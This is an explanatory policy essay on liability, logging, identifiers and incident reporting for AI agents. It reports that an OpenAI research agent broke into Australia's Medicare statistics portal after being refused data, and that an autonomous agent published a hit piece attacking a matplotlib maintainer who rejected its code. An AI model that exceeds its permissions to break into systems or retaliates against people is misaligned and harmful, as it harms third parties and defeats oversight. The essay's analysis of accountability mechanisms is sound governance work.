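The argument for making users pay is that they choose the task and benefit from the result. Some members also worried that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. These arguments have some force against a user who ignores clear warnings or tells the agent to do something risky, but much less against Alice, who took sensible precautions and couldn't have inspected the model. If users bore the whole loss, providers would have little incentive to make agents safer, because few customers can compare the safety of agents before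 buying.

The group also considered making several companies jointly liable from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, or from one that the law named in advance because it could afford to pay or was close to the victim. That company would compensate the victim and then recover shares from the others according to how much control each had. The companies would still spend time and money on the technical dispute between them, but the victim would not have to wait for the outcome.

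Legislators could limit such liability by applying it only to high-risk uses or consumer products, by capping the amount, or by covering only victims within a set number of steps from the agent. In Alice's case, a one-step limit might allow compensation for Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not for the customers who lost money when criminals used the leaked data. Those customers would then have to rely on the less drastic measures the group discussed, such as legal presumptions, duties to keep records and a quick, cheap forum for disputes about AI.

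For a consumer agent like Alice's, the stronger arguments are for making the provider pay first, because neither the user nor the victims can judge or change how the agent behaves. The arguments are more evenly balanced for the engineering firm, because it chose its agent's permissions, could have negotiated with the provider and has a contract with the client it let down.

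## Can an agent's action be traced to someone who must answer for it?

Rules about blame and compensation are of little use to someone who can't find out what happened. If the client in Lyon complains about a false delivery date, nobody can be made to explain the promise or bear the consequences until someone establishes which agent wrote the email, who gave it the task, whether it had permission to promise dates, and who learned of the mistake and when.

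In principle, a software agent's actions should be easier to trace than a person's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build AI agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail, which human assistants don't do. But agents work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses activity logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers as ways to see what agents are doing. In later work on infrastructure for agents, Chan and co-authors propose ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

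### Logs, identifiers and credentials

An activity log records an agent's instructions, the tools it used, the messages it sent and the approvals it received, with the time of each. The software that runs the agent has to produce the log, because the agent's own summary may be false. The log should also record changes to the settings. In the earlier example, the head of IT switched off the approval prompt for outgoing mail, and a log of only the agent's actions would not show that he did.

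The client can't see the firm's log, so he needs something that comes with the message. An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved and may show which one. Chan and colleagues want identifiers to cover everything an agent does, including its use of other companies' services, whereas watermarks cover only text, images or audio. In separate work, Chan and co-authors suggest giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, because the name of a product used by millions barely narrows the search.

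Many programs send websites a line of text with the program's name, called a user-agent string, but any other program can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the provider has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from that provider's agent, but not which customer gave the instruction, so the provider has to look that up.

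A delegation credential records what a user has allowed an agent to do. The employee's credential might allow the agent to book hotels in Lyon for the engineering firm, at up to €200 a night, until Friday. The firm signs it, and the hotel's software checks the signature and the limits before accepting a booking. If the agent passes the job to another company's agent, it can issue that agent a second credential with the same or tighter limits, so the hotel can trace the permission back to the firm. In IMDA's invented case, Alice told her agent in writing to ask before any high-impact action, but nobody outside the conversation could see that limit. A credential would have made the limit visible to the companies the agent dealt with, but it would have stopped only the actions that somebody checked against it.

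In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such measures in the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
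| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

Six of the agents used identifiers resembling an ordinary Chrome browser's, along with home or local internet addresses, so websites would tend to mistake them for human visitors. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so they may have missed features that developers never documented. Only four developers gave substantive comments on the findings. The survey also predates August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duty began to apply, so the number that disclose may have risen since.

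### Two logs and one wrong booking

Even complete logs can leave the cause of a mistake unknown when two companies each hold half of them. Suppose the employee needs a room in Lyon on Monday night, before her Tuesday morning meeting. Her firm's agent passes the request to a travel company's agent, which books a non-refundable room for Tuesday night.

| Time | The firm's log | The travel company's log |
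|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Requested a room for Tuesday's meeting | |
| 10:03 | | Received a request for a room on Tuesday |
| 10:04 | Received confirmation | Booked Tuesday night |

Both logs may be accurate, but each contains only a summary of the message. The firm's agent may have asked for the wrong night, or the travel company's agent may have misread a request for the right one. Each company can blame the other, and the employee has no way to tell who is right.

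The companies could settle this by giving the request a shared reference number and each keeping a copy of the exact text, signed by the sender. If the text reads "Monday night", the travel company's agent made the mistake. If it reads "a room for the meeting on Tuesday", they will know what happened but may still disagree about whose fault it was, since one agent was vague and the other guessed. Both companies also need to have agreed on a format beforehand.

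Responsibility for an agent's action is also hard to trace when one company builds the agent on another's platform. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform can't anticipate every setting where its customers will use the agent, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. An investigator would need records from both companies, and their contract could require each to preserve and share them after an incident.

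### Owners and incident notice

Each agent needs a named owner as well as records, because someone has to answer complaints. The owner should be a person at the deployer who understands what the agent may do, has the power to stop it and has to explain what it did. The owner also needs to hear about problems and know whom to tell, because third parties often can't protect themselves until somebody informs them. The client can rearrange his work if he learns on Wednesday that the delivery date was false, but not if he learns on the day of the delivery.

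Singapore's IMDA addressed the organisations that deploy agents in a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks them to do four things:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit them, for example by restricting the tools and data an agent can use
- make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing up responsibilities and choosing the points at which a human must approve
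- apply technical controls and tests throughout the agent's life
- give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly

An organisation that followed this advice would decide who answers for each agent before anything went wrong. But the framework is guidance for deployers, and it gives outsiders, such as the client, no right to see a log or receive a warning.

### The Medicare breach

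In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

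Other accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
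| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information.

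OpenAI had the logs all along, but for almost eight weeks nobody examined them for this kind of behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began the review that uncovered the breach only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Real-time monitoring could have removed most of this delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. At that speed, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 21 June.

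With an identifier, the agency would have known whom to contact, but only if it had noticed the intrusion, which it hadn't. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. An identifier could still have helped indirectly, because the portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent broke in, and the agency could have set an alert for any identified AI agent that kept trying after a refusal.

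A delegation credential would probably have changed the least. A credential that allowed the agent only to read published statistics would have documented that the agent exceeded its permissions, which nobody disputes. It would not have kept the agent out, because the flawed server carried out instructions without checking who had sent them. The limit would have worked only if OpenAI had enforced it itself, by blocking any request that did more than read public pages.

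Without an alarm, an owner with the power to stop the agent could have done nothing that night. The owner would have been useful after 12 August, when OpenAI knew about the breach but took another 29 days to report it. Kwon said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. An owner whose job included notifying victims would have had a reason to act sooner and to look for someone with authority at the agency.

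A deadline for incident notice would have shortened the same 29 days. But the notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. The portal then stayed online for four more days while staff checked the report. Information Age's documents show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Notifying the attacked organisation is therefore different from notifying the people whose data it holds. The difference mattered little here, since no patient records appear to have leaked.

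A government review recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government has since promised legislation requiring rapid notification (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Such a duty works only if the company responsible finds the incident and admits to it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The week before the hearing, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Few companies could afford that, so smaller ones would need to detect problems as they happen. Outside auditors would also have to check some of the records, because a company that reports nothing may have searched poorly or not at all.

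### The agent without an owner

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh knew at once that an AI agent had attacked him in a blog post, but he couldn't find out whose agent it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting tool for the Python programming language. Willison (2026) reported at the time that an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent had submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh had rejected it. The agent replied with a link to the post it had written, which accused him of prejudice.

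The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, so there was no obvious company whose customer records might identify its operator. Shambaugh turned to its public activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The timing suggests that no person was typing, but it can't show what instructions the agent had received.

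The person running the agent came forward six days after the attack, but anonymously. The Decoder reports that they apologised and denied commissioning or reading the post. A follow-up on The Shamblog quotes the person's account, in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and answer comments without asking. The person had also switched the agent between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did.

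Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its owner had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. These are one victim's guesses, although he had studied the evidence closely. A full log might have settled the question, but only the owner could have supplied it, and the owner had the most to lose if it showed an order to attack.

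An identifier linked to a verified owner would have helped more in Shambaugh's case than in the Medicare case. GitHub could have held the owner's name and passed on Shambaugh's complaint the same day. He has called for rules that require agents to be identified and their owners to be traceable, and that oblige platforms to enforce this. Such rules would be easier to impose on companies than on someone running an open-source agent at home, who could register its account as a human's. Platforms would then have to detect unlabelled agents and might wrongly flag people.

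The Rathbun agent also shows that the power to stop an agent is not enough. Its owner could have stopped it at any time but left it running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported the hostile reaction, the owner told it only to "act more professional". By the time of the follow-up, Shambaugh had asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its account was no longer active. Shambaugh had received an explanation and an apology, but the owner avoided most of the consequences by remaining anonymous.

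### Privacy, surveillance and owners in name only

The log of an agent with access to a mailbox will contain other people's secrets, such as the client's remark that his company is short of cash. A central store of such logs would attract thieves and give its operator a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues describe versions of their measures that collect different amounts of data, and discuss privacy and the concentration of power.

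Much of this risk is avoidable. Each company can keep its own logs, delete them after a fixed period and hand over only the entries that concern an incident. For research on how agents behave, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have protected privacy by running test tasks instead of reading real users' logs. An identifier can also be a number that is matched to a name only after a justified complaint. The woman who sends an agent to ask about flats while leaving a violent partner could then stay anonymous to landlords but not to a court. She would still have to trust whoever keeps the names, and a leak could put her in danger.

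Logs also expose the people who work with agents to scrutiny. If the employee approves 60 emails in ten minutes, the log will show that she spent an average of ten seconds on each, and her manager could use this to discipline her. But the log could also be her best defence, because it would show how many messages the manager had sent her and how little of each appeared on her screen. How the log is used depends on who can open it. The firm could give managers only team totals, allow access to individual records only after an incident, and give the employee the same access as the people investigating her.

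Finally, a firm could meet a demand for named owners by naming one manager as the owner of 300 agents. He would take the blame for failures he had no chance of preventing, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. Clients or an auditor could test for this by picking an agent at random, asking him what it is allowed to do, and timing how long he takes to stop it. The software must also let him stop that agent alone. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms only allow users to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, and an owner with only those options will usually let one doubtful email go.
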